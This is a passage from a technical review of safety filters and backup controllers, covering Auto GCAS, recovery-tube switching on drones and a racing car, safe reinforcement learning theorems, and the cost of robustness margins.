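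When the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down near it. As the aircraft neared the limit, λ rose and the backup pushed it away. This lowered λ, and the pilot pushed the aircraft back. The oscillation would hurt tasks that require a steady altitude exactly at the limit. A steeper blending function or a stronger backup would reduce it, but both take control away from the pilot, and the team had chosen to prioritize the pilot's authority.

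λ also stayed below 1 throughout this test. The formula gives λ = 1 only when h_I is zero, so the aircraft never quite reached the edge of the set that the filter calculated.

The filter also started to intervene relatively far above the floor. Singletary and colleagues attribute this conservatism to the backup manoeuvre and the blending function, and describe a trade-off between late intervention and smooth flight. The tests therefore support the claim that the filter keeps altitude and position within their limits, but they support the claim that it allows flight at the edge only if some distance from the edge is acceptable.

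The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some of the tests. A filter protects only against the failures its designers have listed, and this one had no limits on changes in airspeed, which the model also left out. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wing meets the air.

All the limits in these tests were artificial. Crossing the floor at 18,700 feet would not have destroyed the aircraft, and F-16 pilots routinely exceed 4 g. This made it possible to try to cross the limits deliberately, but it meant that nobody relied on the filter to prevent a crash. A perfect record over 14 tests is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to 19% per test.

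### Auto GCAS

The US Air Force already relies on a simpler system of the same family, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an intact aircraft into the ground. The pilot has usually become disoriented or has lost consciousness in a hard turn.

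Engineers had tried to solve this problem with warnings. Air Force Magazine reports that the F-16 received six warning systems before Auto GCAS, and that the accident rate per flight hour did not change. An unconscious pilot cannot react to a warning. Conscious pilots often found that the warnings came too early, and some ignored them or switched the systems off. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), and her team concluded that a successful system had to fly the recovery itself and be "nuisance free".

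The designers accordingly ranked their requirements, which Shapiro lists in *Point of Recovery* in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Putting the system's purpose last makes sense because pilots can disable Auto GCAS, and it prevents no collisions when it is off. Permissiveness is therefore necessary for safety here, as well as useful for performance.

To find out when an intervention would be a nuisance, the team had pilots fly at the ground at many dive and bank angles. The pilots did not want to come closer than about 1.5 seconds to impact. The designers then set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is too late for a human to recover unaided but early enough for a computer.

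The method resembles a backup set with a switch instead of a blend. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the computer continually simulates a recovery manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, and compares the simulated path with the highest points of the ground ahead. If the path would touch the terrain, the system warns the pilot, flies the manoeuvre and then returns control. A fixed minimum altitude could not replace this check, because a minimum low enough to allow low-level flying may be far too low for a jet to begin recovering from a steep, fast dive.

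AFRL finished its development tests in 2010 after 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups. Shapiro reports that none of them failed, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.18% under the conditions of the tests. The Air Force began installing the system in September 2014. Later, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and the jet fell from over 3 miles (4.8 km) to below 4,400 feet (1.3 km) before Auto GCAS rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive.

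Official counts of such rescues differ because the Air Force published them at different times. Shapiro reports four pilots saved by mid-2016. An AFRL article written in or after December 2020 reports 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. The highest count, in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. That page is undated but must be later than the article, since the total can only rise. The system has already saved more pilots than the 10 that the Air Force in 2016 expected it to save over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. The F-35 has also had the system since 2019, and Israel is about to install it on its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

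Auto GCAS avoids most of the conflict between safety and performance because of the gap between 1.5 and 0.8 seconds. Flying closer to impact than 1.5 seconds doesn't help pilots with their mission, so a system that acts only after that point doesn't prevent them from doing anything useful. A racing driver has no such gap, because braking a tenth of a second later saves time right up to the point where the car can no longer make the corner. Any filter that acts before that point therefore slows the driver down.

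### Certifying the recovery

Berrueta and colleagues address this harder case. They keep Simplex's split between a performance controller and a backup, but object to blending their commands because the result matches neither controller's command and the system loses performance whenever the filter is active. They also object that the backup-set test gives only a yes or no, not how fast the backup will bring the system back or how large a disturbance it can withstand.

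They propose certifying only the backup, which they call the recovery mode. The engineers choose a reference trajectory that the recovery mode would follow, such as a cautious line around a racetrack. They then prove that, under the recovery mode, nearby trajectories move closer together at a rate of at least γ, a property called contraction. The distance between trajectories combines errors in position, speed and orientation into one number, with weights that the engineers choose to make the proof work.

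The *recovery tube* contains every state whose distance from the reference at that moment is at most r. Two more conditions apply throughout the tube: no state in it may be a failure, and the recovery mode may not need more force than the motors or brakes can supply. If a switch to the recovery mode takes place anywhere in the tube at time τ, the distance L from the reference then obeys

L(t) ≤ e^(−γ(t−τ)) L(τ).

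The system therefore stays in the tube and approaches the reference exponentially. With γ = 0.14 per second, the value for the drone described below, the distance to the reference halves about every five seconds.

A second theorem accounts for disturbances and model errors. If together they push the system away from the reference at a rate of at most D, the system stays in the tube as long as D ≤ γr, and its distance from the reference eventually falls to D/γ or less. A tube of radius 1 with γ = 0.14 per second can thus withstand a push of 0.14 per second. If the push is half as strong, the system ends up no more than half a radius from the reference.

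Despite its title, *Recoverability, Not Invariance* proves this theorem by using Nagumo's condition to show that the tube is invariant under the recovery mode. The backup, rather than the performance controller, must satisfy the invariance requirement, as in the earlier Simplex and backup-set methods. The paper adds a guaranteed rate of return and an explicit allowance for disturbances.

This allowance shrinks the region in which the system can operate. The recovery mode must move the system inwards from every point on the boundary of its tube, which is generally impossible on the edge of the largest safe set, so the tube has to lie inside that edge. Berrueta and colleagues measured the difference on an artificial system with two state variables, whose exact safe set they know. After they enlarged the tube step by step, it covered 82.9% of the safe set's area. It was 31.7% larger than a backup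 set with a horizon of 1.25, but a backup set with a horizon of 2.29 matched it.

#### The switching rule

The computer predicts where the performance controller will take the system over the next few seconds and finds when the predicted path first leaves the tube. The switch may happen at any time up to then, but not later, even if the predicted path returns to the tube.

The computer chooses among the permitted moments by minimising a score with three parts: how far the system is from the reference, how much a short recovery would help compared with carrying on, and how abruptly the commands would change. The main theorem shows that every permitted moment is safe, whatever its score, so a poor choice may make the handover rough or needlessly early, but not unsafe. The performance controller's commands reach the system unchanged until the switch.

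#### The drone trials

Berrueta and colleagues tested the method in 20 simulated flights of a four-rotor drone (quadrotor). The drone had to fly 12 m past an obstacle whose exact size was unknown, as quickly as possible in gusty wind. The obstacle's half-widths lay between 0.66 and 0.80 m. The performance controller followed a fast plan based on a ball of radius only 0.30 m, while the recovery mode followed a path around the largest possible obstacle. They ran each method on the same 20 trials.

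| Method | Reached the goal | Mean time | Mean path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier filter | 0 of 20 | none | none |
| Backup filter (blending) | 20 of 20 | 6.72 s | 13.40 m |
| Recovery tube (switching) | 20 of 20 | 5.21 s | 12.34 m |

The standard barrier filter hit the obstacle every time, but Berrueta and colleagues had set it to avoid the 0.30 m ball, which is smaller than any obstacle in the trials. It was enforcing the wrong safe set, so we can infer little about barrier functions from these collisions. The backup filter is a fairer comparison because it was given the largest possible obstacle size and used the same two controllers. On average, the new method arrived 22.5% sooner than the backup filter and flew a 7.9% shorter path. Its smallest clearance from the obstacle was 0.15 m, compared with 0.23 m for the backup filter.

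It is less clear that the aggressive controller produced this gain. The drone stayed inside the tube around the recovery trajectory, so it was never more than 0.08 m from where the recovery mode would have put it at that moment. A drone that used the recovery mode from the start would have flown almost the same route on almost the same schedule, but the comparison does not include one. The trials therefore show that switching once can lose much less time than blending continuously, but not how much time an uncertified controller saves over the trusted one.

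The guarantee also did not fully cover these flights, because the gusts were stronger than the second theorem allows. Berrueta and colleagues verified the tubes by computer, checking more than 350,000 small regions, but only for flight without disturbances. In seven trials the drone reached the boundary of the tube before the planned moment, and an immediate switch brought it back each time. This is encouraging evidence that the method is robust beyond what was proved, though 20 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

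#### The racing car in the rain

The team then installed the system on a full-size autonomous IndyNXT racing car and drove it in the rain at the Putnam Park Road Course, at up to 20 m/s (72 km/h). The performance controller followed an aggressive line that needed more grip than the wet track offered, while the recovery mode followed a more cautious line. About ten times a second, each planner predicted its path for the next five seconds. The car switched to recovery if the aggressive planner's predicted path left the tube or would soon make a safe handover impossible.

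To keep the calculation fast enough, Berrueta and colleagues reduced the state to two numbers, the car's sideways distance from the cautious line and how fast that distance changed. The tube allowed a distance of up to 1.41 m if it was not changing, or a sideways speed of up to 0.82 m/s if the car was exactly on the line.

In 30 minutes of driving, the system carried out eight recoveries. In one of them, the computer predicted a violation 1.68 seconds ahead and scheduled the switch for 0.93 seconds before it. The sideways error peaked below 0.5 m and then decayed. Across the eight recoveries, the median sum of the two errors (in metres and metres per second) fell from 0.38 just before the switch to 0.04 afterwards, and every value after recovery was lower than every value before a switch.

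These results show that the method works in real time on a real car with uncertain grip. They provide less evidence about driving near the edge. With the weights that Berrueta and colleagues used, a combined error of 0.38 puts the car less than halfway from the cautious line to the boundary of the tube, so in at least half of the recoveries the switch came well before the boundary. Early switching is hard to avoid when the decision relies on a forecast. Berrueta and colleagues say that the car gave up performance for safety only during the recoveries, but they give no lap times and did not run a filtered car for comparison, so we don't know how much faster the car was than one that followed the cautious line throughout.

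### Trusting the backup and switching in time

All these systems allow an unproven controller to run, provided that the backup works from the state in which it takes over. On the racing car, this assumes that the sideways error and its rate of change are enough to predict how both will develop. Yet a tyre already using most of its grip to brake has less left for steering, so the same sideways error can be harder to correct at a higher speed. Berrueta and colleagues treat such effects as model errors, which the tube can absorb only up to the limit γr. The proof still needs a reliable bound on those errors in the rain, where good models are hardest to obtain. The recovery mode needs this bound only for the cautious manoeuvre, which is easier to test than every manoeuvre an aggressive controller might attempt.

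A backup that protects against one danger can cause another. Air Force Magazine points out that the pull-up of Auto GCAS could fly a jet into another aircraft. AFRL's companion system against mid-air collisions therefore chooses from nine manoeuvres and coordinates its choice with the other aircraft. Combining the two systems meant setting priorities between commands that might conflict, so that avoiding one kind of collision does not cause the other.

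The switch must also come in time. Berrueta and colleagues write that the performance controller has no modelling requirement, and their guarantee does not depend on predicting its path correctly, because the computer measures the real state again at every update. But between two updates the controller can still carry the system out of the tube. To rule this out, they use the recovery energy E, which is half the square of the distance L, and require

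E + hĖ + ½Kh² ≤ E_max,

where h is the time until the next check, Ė is the rate at which E is changing, E_max is its value on the boundary of the tube, and K is a bound on how sharply that rate can change. Suppose E_max is 0.5, E is 0.4, Ė is 0.5 per second and K is 4 per second squared. The left side is 0.47 for a check after 0.1 seconds, which is safe, and 0.58 for a check after 0.2 seconds, which is too late.

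The value of K depends on the performance controller. An engineer must know the most a neural network could move the system within one interval, but does not have to predict what the network will do. The limits of the motors and brakes can provide this bound for any controller, but relying on them means assuming the worst case, which makes the switch happen earlier.

Handing over takes time as well. On the racing car it took about half a second, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m. The software also acted on a predicted violation only if several successive predictions placed it at a consistent location. This prevents false alarms, the problem that made pilots switch off their warning systems, but it uses up some of the time available for the handover. The five-second forecast left enough time for both delays on the track, but a hazard that appears suddenly may not.

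The theorems of Berrueta and colleagues cover a single switch to the recovery mode, which then stays active. The racing car made eight recoveries in one run, so it must have returned to aggressive driving at least seven times. Berrueta and colleagues leave a certified condition for that return to future work. A dwell time like the one on the parcel robot gives the system time to settle, but the system runs at the backup's slower pace throughout.

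## Does enforcing safety lower the best performance an agent can reach?

The performance a system loses while under its backup controller is specific to one design. Enforcing safety might also lower performance in a way that no design can avoid. Ruling out unsafe policies can never raise the best achievable performance, and, as with the drivers approaching the wall, it leaves that performance unchanged only if one of the best policies overall is already safe.

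### Three routes past a cliff

Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes past a cliff. A shortcut across the cliff face earns 10 per trip before the cost of falls, but the robot falls on 1% of those trips. A path along the edge earns 9 and an inland road earns 6. The robot never falls on either of these.

If each fall subtracts C points, the shortcut averages 10 − 0.01C points per trip, so it beats the edge path only if C is below 100. Insisting on safety loses 1 point per trip for an owner who ignores falls, but nothing for an owner who subtracts 100 or more points per fall. Over 100 trips, the probability of at least one fall on the shortcut is 63%.

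A perfect safety filter blocks only the shortcut, so the robot can still earn 9 points on the edge path. A conservative filter also blocks the edge path, even though it is safe, and leaves the robot with the 6 points from the inland road. This unnecessary 3-point loss gives an owner whose only filter is conservative more reason to switch it off, because the shortcut is a better choice than the inland road as long as the penalty for a fall is less than 400 points.

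Massiani and colleagues proved that in systems without randomness, any large enough penalty for failure makes the best policies safe. Any penalty above 100 also does this for the robot, but only because no route has a risk of falling between zero and 1%. Suppose the robot could choose a route with any probability p of falling, and that route earned 9 + 10√p before a penalty of C for falling. The best choice would then be p = 25/C², which beats the edge path by 25/C on average. Even with a penalty of 1,000, the robot would accept a 1 in 40,000 chance of falling to gain 0.025 points. No finite penalty would bring the risk to zero, but a hard constraint would, and the robot would earn 9.

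### The separation theorem

In October 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that an agent learning under a perfect filter can do as well as the best safe policy. The proof assumes a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes a state s, chooses an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The next state s′ is random, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

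A *safety-critical* decision process adds the hard constraint described earlier, under which an action is safe only if it is certain to keep the system in the safe set. A perfect filter φ turns each proposed action a into an executed action φ(s, a), and it meets two conditions in every state of the safe set:

1. φ(s, a) is safe, whatever the agent proposes.
2. φ(s, a) = a if the proposed action is already safe.

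The filter does not have to choose the safe action nearest to the proposal. Any safe replacement will do.

In the *filtered* decision process, the filter is part of the environment. The agent proposes an action a, but its reward and the next state depend on φ(s, a). The agent's learning algorithm doesn't need to account for the filter.

The theorem has three parts. First, the agent never leaves the safe set during training, however badly it acts. Second, an algorithm that provably converges on ordinary decision processes also converges on the filtered one. Third, if the learned policy is within ε of the best value in the filtered process, that policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the value of the best safe policy in the original process.

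The first claim follows step by step: the agent starts in the safe set, and every executed action keeps it there. For the second, the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process with fixed rules and bounded rewards, so the existing convergence proofs apply to it. The third claim rests on a comparison of two equations. Let V(s) be the best value an agent can achieve from state s. In the filtered process it satisfies

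V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where E denotes the expected value after the executed action. For the best safe policy, the equation is

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

Condition 1 ensures that φ(s, a) is always safe, and condition 2 ensures that the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same safe actions. Each equation has only one solution, because applying its right-hand side to two different candidates for V reduces the gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. So the two solutions are the same.

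Suppose the filter replaces the delivery robot's shortcut with the inland road. A robot that always proposes the shortcut then earns 6. But the filter leaves the edge path unchanged, so a robot that tries all three proposals learns that the edge path earns 9.

Parts of this result are older. In their 2024 work on co-optimisation, Wang and colleagues proved that, in systems without randomness, the best achievable performance is the same whether the designer forbids unsafe states or the actions that lead out of the safe set. A month before the separation theorem, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) showed that the best achievable value is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. Oh and colleagues add the link to the largest safe set. If the filter is stricter but still leaves permitted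 actions unchanged, the same proof shows only that the agent can match the best policy the filter allows. For the robot with the conservative filter, that policy earns 6.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues then trained agents on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments for testing safe learning. In both, the agent drives a small two-wheeled car inside a square wall. In the Goal task, it must reach a fixed point without touching the wall or any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns more reward the faster it drives and the closer it stays to a circle inside the wall. The agent receives 72 sensor values in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, too many to calculate the safe set exactly.

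The experiment compared four methods, each with five random seeds. Three used soft actor-critic (SAC), a common learning algorithm. One of these had a rollout-based filter, another had a value-based filter, and the third had no filter, with a collision ending the episode. The fourth method was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected number of violations.

Both filters used a fallback policy and a safety value that a neural network had learned beforehand. The value-based filter intervened when the learned value fell below a threshold. The rollout-based filter, like the backup-set test, simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car came almost to a standstill without a collision. Standing still is safe in these tasks, so this check works even if the learned value is wrong.

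| Method | Violations during training | Final reward, Goal | Final reward, Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | None | Similar to plain SAC | Highest |
| SAC, value-based filter | Some, but fewer than without a filter | Similar to plain SAC | Similar to plain SAC |
| Plain SAC | Second most on Goal, most on Circle | High | Below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower at first, similar after longer training | Very low at first, then similar to plain SAC |

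The filtered agent's better result on the Circle task is consistent with the argument that a constraint cannot raise the optimum, because the experiment compared learned policies, and plain SAC evidently had not found the best policy within its 150,000 training steps. Oh and colleagues suggest that driving faster made the unfiltered agent hit the wall more often, which cut its episodes short, while the filtered agent gathered useful experience throughout. They saw much less of this benefit on the Goal task, where the shortest path often misses the obstacles anyway.

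These experiments support the claim of safe learning more strongly than the claim of optimality. Nobody knows the highest reward a safe policy could earn on either task, so a result that matches plain SAC may still fall short of that maximum. Plain SAC also lost future reward whenever it crashed, so the comparison does not show how much an agent could earn if crashes did not reduce its reward.

The violation counts also leave out any violations during the filter's training. The fallback policy and its safety value took 2 million simulated steps to learn, compared with 100,000 for the Goal task and 150,000 for the Circle task. Learning the filter requires a simulator or a system that can tolerate failures during training.

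### The conditions behind the theorem

The theorem compares the agent with the best safe policy, not the best policy overall. If the robot's owner loses 20 points when it falls, the shortcut is worth 9.8 points, and even a perfect filter lowers the score by 0.8 points per trip. Oh and colleagues call the trade-off "not inherent", but this is correct only if failure is ruled out or counted as a large enough loss.

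The guarantee of optimality also holds only in the limit of learning, with no bound on how long the agent needs to come within a given ε of optimal performance. Convergence proofs usually require the agent to keep trying all relevant actions in all relevant states, and Oh and colleagues assume that this remains true under the filter. These proofs cover simple cases, such as a table with one entry for each state and action, but generally don't apply to large neural networks.

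A perfect filter requires the exact safe set, which engineers can rarely compute for large systems. The theorem does not quantify how much performance an almost perfect filter loses, and a small error can cause a large loss. If the edge path is 1 m wide and a slightly overcautious filter requires 1.05 m, the robot has to go inland and loses all 3 points.

The theorem assumes that every episode starts inside the safe set, and that the rewards and the rules by which the state changes stay fixed over time. A tyre that wears down during training breaks the second assumption, unless the state includes its wear. Large random disturbances are also a problem, because an action counts as safe only if every possible outcome is safe. With the unbounded Gaussian noise described earlier, the safe set is empty, so no episode can meet the theorem's assumptions.

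Finally, the filter must stay in place after training. If it replaces the shortcut with the edge path during training, the robot earns 9 whichever of the two it proposes, so it doesn't learn to prefer the safe one. If the owner later removes the filter to save computing time, the robot may take the shortcut.

### Why the nearest safe action may not be the best

Many filters choose the safe action closest to the one proposed, a step called projection. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) pointed out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that this wastes performance when the agent has learned its task without the filter.

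Take a machine with two motors. Let p and q be the differences between their power settings and the settings that would be best without a safety limit, and let the loss in performance be

p² + q² + 1.6pq.

Suppose safety requires the first motor to run at least one unit below its best setting, so p ≤ −1. The unfiltered controller proposes p = 0 and q = 0. Projection selects the nearest safe action, p = −1 and q = 0, which has a loss of 1. Raising q to 0.8 lets the second motor make up for part of the missing power and reduces the loss to 0.36, so almost two thirds of the loss under projection is avoidable.

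Gros and colleagues recommend choosing among the safe actions directly. Let Q(s, u) be the total future cost of taking action u in state s and acting as well as safety allows from then on. They prove that always picking the safe action with the lowest Q is the best safe policy, provided the agent has learned Q correctly for all safe actions. A better safe policy would have to choose a safe action with a lower Q in at least one state, which is impossible.

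Many algorithms instead adjust the policy in small steps along the gradient of performance. Gros and colleagues show that the usual formula for a deterministic policy generally gives the wrong gradient if it ignores the projection. Their correction multiplies the gradient by a matrix that removes the directions the filter blocks. For policies that choose actions at random, the correction is instead to evaluate the executed action but update the probability of the proposed one.

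An agent trained with the filter in place can still have trouble learning from proposals that the filter changes. If p may be at most −1, the filter turns p = −0.9 and p = 5 into the same executed action. The agent receives the same reward for both, so it cannot learn that the first was nearly safe and the second was far from safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. In the two-motor example, the agent can still learn the right value of q. But where two safety limits meet at a corner, the filter can map a whole region of proposals to a single action, and the agent no longer learns which way to change either motor.

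Markgraf and colleagues illustrate the effect with a drone that must balance in the air. They trained a network to estimate the value of each action in one state, then improved a proposed action over 50 steps. Without a filter, the proposal reached the best action, which was safe. With a filter in the environment, the proposal never entered the safe set, and the action the filter would have executed instead was not the best one either. The theorem guarantees that a good policy exists in the filtered process, but a gradient-based algorithm may not find it.

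A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action, which encourages the agent to propose actions closer to the safe set. According to Markgraf and colleagues, in earlier experiments such agents often outperformed those with a constant penalty or none, and tests on a real drone confirmed this. The penalty does not change the best deterministic behaviour, because a policy that proposes only safe actions never incurs it. An agent that explores by adding noise to its actions does incur it near the edge, where some of its proposals are unsafe, so the penalty can push the agent away from the edge during training.

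### Optimal at each moment or over time

A filter can also be optimal at every moment and still do badly over a whole task. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (Krstic, 2021) examines this for filters based on control barrier functions, which minimise the change to the operator's command at each moment without considering what happens later. Krstic calls these filters "myopically optimal".

His simplest example is equivalent to the machine that sets its speed directly and may approach a wall at no more than αd, with α = 1 per second. If the operator commands a speed v₀, the standard filter allows

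v = min{v₀, d}.

To make a filter that is optimal over all future time, Krstic doubles the correction:

v = min{v₀, 2d − v₀}.

Suppose the operator always commands 5 m/s. At 3 m from the wall, the standard filter reduces the speed to 3 m/s and the doubled one reduces it to 1 m/s. The doubled filter stops the machine at 2.5 m and drives it backwards at any shorter distance. A machine that starts more than 2.5 m away therefore never gets closer than that under the doubled filter, while the standard filter lets it get as close to the wall as the operator likes.

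The doubled filter is "optimal" only for a particular objective. In *inverse* optimality, the designer starts with a controller and then looks for a meaningful objective that it optimises. Krstic's objective rewards distance from the wall as well as following the operator's commands. By this measure, the standard filter's penalty eventually reaches 1.25 per second while it holds the machine at the wall, whereas the doubled filter's falls to zero at 2.5 m. The standard filter does better on a task that rewards being closer to the wall, and Krstic himself describes inverse-optimal filters as more conservative than the standard one. So optimality over time doesn't help a system that has to work at the edge unless the objective includes the task.

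The filter's lack of foresight matters most when the controller behind it does not account for the filter. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such controllers kept choosing unsafe actions and the filter kept overriding them. This causes *chattering*, an oscillation like that of the X-62 when its pilot pushed towards an altitude limit. A related problem is *deadlock*. If a robot drives straight at a wide wall to reach a goal on the other side, the nearest safe command is a slower one in the same direction. The robot creeps up to the wall and stays there, although it could safely drive around it.

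Wang and colleagues measured this kind of loss with a simulated boat in a strong current. The boat had to avoid two obstacles and stay as close as possible to a target for two seconds. One controller planned the whole route using only safe actions. The other combined a planner that merely penalised collisions with a filter that corrected its commands. Both stayed safe when started from each of 100 random points, but the filtered planner scored 23% worse on average at staying close to the target. In one run, it got trapped early and scored 41% worse.

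The filter accounts for only part of that difference. In the 19 runs that the planner completed safely without a filter, its cost was already 15% higher on average than that of the controller that planned with safe actions. That controller needed 21 minutes of advance computation for a system with only two state variables, and the method does not scale to large systems.

### When avoiding failure is not enough

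Besides enforcing safety, some predictive filters require the system to settle at a target state. They ensure this by making J, a measure of the remaining distance and effort, fall at every step. This rules out safe detours, because a robot may first need to move away from its target to get around an obstacle.

*Safety-Aware Performance Boosting for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Saccani, Shen and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this rule. At each step, J must fall by at least (1 − ρ)s, where s is the cost of the previous step. Earlier filters kept ρ below 1. If s is 2 and ρ is 0.5, for example, J must fall by at least 1. The new filter lets ρ rise above 1 while the performance controller is sending strong commands. If s is still 2 and ρ is 1.5, J may rise by up to 1. As the commands fade, ρ returns to its normal value and the system settles. Saccani and colleagues prove, for a model without noise,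 that the new filter allows every safe trajectory that the fixed rule allows, and more. They demonstrate it on an inverted pendulum that has to avoid a moving obstacle.

The opposite problem arises when a filter keeps the system safe but leads it into a state from which it can no longer complete its task. For example, a robot needs a run-up to jump a gap. If the filter slows the robot down to keep it from falling in, it cannot cross.

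Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, designed a filter for tasks of this kind. The system must avoid failure, reach a target set and stay there from the moment it first arrives, a requirement called *strict reach-avoid-stay*. They build the filter in two stages:

1. Find the part of the target set in which the system can stay safely forever.
2. Find the states from which the system can reach that part without failing or entering the target too early, at a point where it could not stay.

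The filter then changes commands as little as possible while keeping the system in these states. In a car race, for example, the target is to be at least one car length ahead of the opponent. A driver who enters a corner too fast may get ahead for a moment but then run wide and lose the lead. The filter rejects such a move even if it would not cause a crash.

Oh and colleagues tested three filters in simulated two-lap races between small F1TENTH cars, running 1,000 races per filter. All the cars used the same driving controller. An overtake counted only if the car kept its lead for five seconds, after which a new opponent appeared further ahead.

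| Filter | Races without a collision | Overtakes per race | Time for two laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure only | 98.2% | 1.00 | 111.4 s |
| Reach the lead and avoid failure | 56.8% | 3.59 | 116.4 s |
| Reach the lead, avoid failure and stay ahead | 98.0% | 9.63 | 97.4 s |

The new filter was about as safe as the one that only avoided failure, but its car made nearly ten times as many overtakes and finished 14 seconds sooner. The other car got stuck behind slower opponents. The filter designed to take the lead but not necessarily keep it did worst on both safety and time, because its car often got ahead briefly and then collided or lost its place.

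The difference was even larger for a four-legged robot that had to jump a 25 cm gap while a simulated adversary pushed it with up to 30 newtons. In 1,000 attempts per filter, the robot crossed, landed and stayed safe 86.9% of the time with the new filter and 0.7% with the avoid-only filter. Both filters used the same controller, which could only walk towards the far side, so the new filter had to produce the jump itself. Oh and colleagues also show a real robot making the jump with the new filter.

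These results are consistent with the separation theorem. A perfect avoid-only filter would allow every safe overtaking manoeuvre, and an agent trained with it could in principle learn to overtake. Here the driving controller was fixed, so it could not adapt to the filter. Much of the gain therefore comes from moving part of the task into the filter. This weakens the separation between safety and performance, so an engineer must build a new reach-avoid-stay filter whenever the target changes. The comparison also lacks a car without a filter, so it does not show how much the avoid-only filter reduced performance.

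The proof for the new filter guarantees that success remains possible, but not that the system ever reaches the target. For example, a car could follow its opponent forever in a position from which it could still overtake. The guarantee also assumes exact values for both stages, but the filters in these tests used neural networks to approximate them. Even without disturbances, the car with the new filter collided in 2% of its races.

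## How much margin is needed when the edge is known only roughly, and what does it cost?

Engineers seldom know exactly where the edge of a safe set lies, so they keep a *margin*, a deliberate distance from their best estimate of it. A wider margin makes crossing the edge less likely but usually lowers performance. Engineers therefore need to know how much performance a margin sacrifices and how likely it is to be too small.

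### The price of a margin

Let V(b) be the best performance a system can reach under a limit b, such as the length of road available for braking. Economists call the slope of V the *shadow price* of the limit. It is the performance that one more unit of b would add, so a small margin m costs about

shadow price × m.

A limit that does not restrict the system has a shadow price of zero. A driver stuck behind a lorry at 15 m/s loses nothing if the highest permitted speed falls from 29.7 to 28.0 m/s.

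For the car approaching a wall, the highest safe speed at distance d is v = √(2μgd), where μ is the friction coefficient. This speed changes with μ at a rate of v/(2μ), which is 16.5 m/s per unit of friction when the car is 50 m from the wall and μ = 0.9. Planning for a coefficient of 0.8 instead of 0.9 should therefore lower the safe speed by about 1.65 m/s. The exact reduction is 1.70 m/s, from 29.7 to 28.0 m/s, or just under 6%. On the 100 m run to the wall, a driver who brakes early enough for a coefficient of 0.8 takes 5.26 seconds instead of 5.05.

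The shadow price estimates the loss well only where V is nearly linear. At 50 m from the wall, stopping 1 m early reduces speed by 0.3 m/s. At 1 m from the wall, the shadow price predicts a loss of 2.1 m/s, but the same margin removes the entire 4.2 m/s because no distance is left. Performance can also jump, as it did when an extra 5 cm of margin closed the edge path to the delivery robot.

### Robust and chance constraints

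A *robust* constraint must hold for every value in a stated range, called the uncertainty set. The driver who allows for any friction between 0.5 and 0.9 obeys such a constraint. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) tested how much ordinary optimal solutions need this protection, using 90 linear programs from a standard library. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum under limits that are also weighted sums, and many of the weights in these problems were physical measurements that nobody could know exactly.

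Ben-Tal and Nemirovski solved each of the 90 problems as if the numbers were exact, then randomly changed the uncertain ones by up to 0.01%. In 13 problems, the solution now broke at least one constraint by more than half its limit. They solved the fragile problems again with robust constraints that protected against errors of 0.1%, ten times those in the test. This protection never worsened the objective by more than 1%.

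Their antenna example helps explain why the optimum was so fragile and why making it robust sacrificed so little performance. The antenna has 40 rings, and the designer chooses how strongly to amplify each one, aiming for a signal between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions and as little as possible elsewhere. The optimal design has an unwanted signal of only 0.018, but if each amplifier is off by up to 0.1%, that rises to between 97 and 536. Errors that small can have such an effect only if the amplifier settings are thousands of times larger than the signal they produce and almost cancel out. A robust design avoids this cancellation. Its unwanted signal is 0.065 without errors and still about 0.065 with them.

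These losses were small because many solutions were almost as good as the optimum, and some of them were robust. A braking car has no such alternatives because less grip always means a lower safe speed. A 10% margin on friction therefore reduces the speed by about 5%, however well the driver plans.

Guarding against the worst case in every number at once can be wasteful. Suppose 100 independent errors of up to 1 cm each affect a robot's position. If all of them push the same way, the robot is off by 1 m, but this almost never happens. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim let the engineer choose a number Γ and protect the system only against Γ of its n errors taking their worst values together. If the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, the chance that this protection fails is at most

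e^(−Γ²/(2n)).

With n = 100 and Γ = 37, the bound is about 0.1%, and the robot needs a margin of 37 cm instead of 1 m. The "price of robustness" in the paper's title is the performance lost for a given level of protection. The engineer decides how much to give up by choosing Γ.

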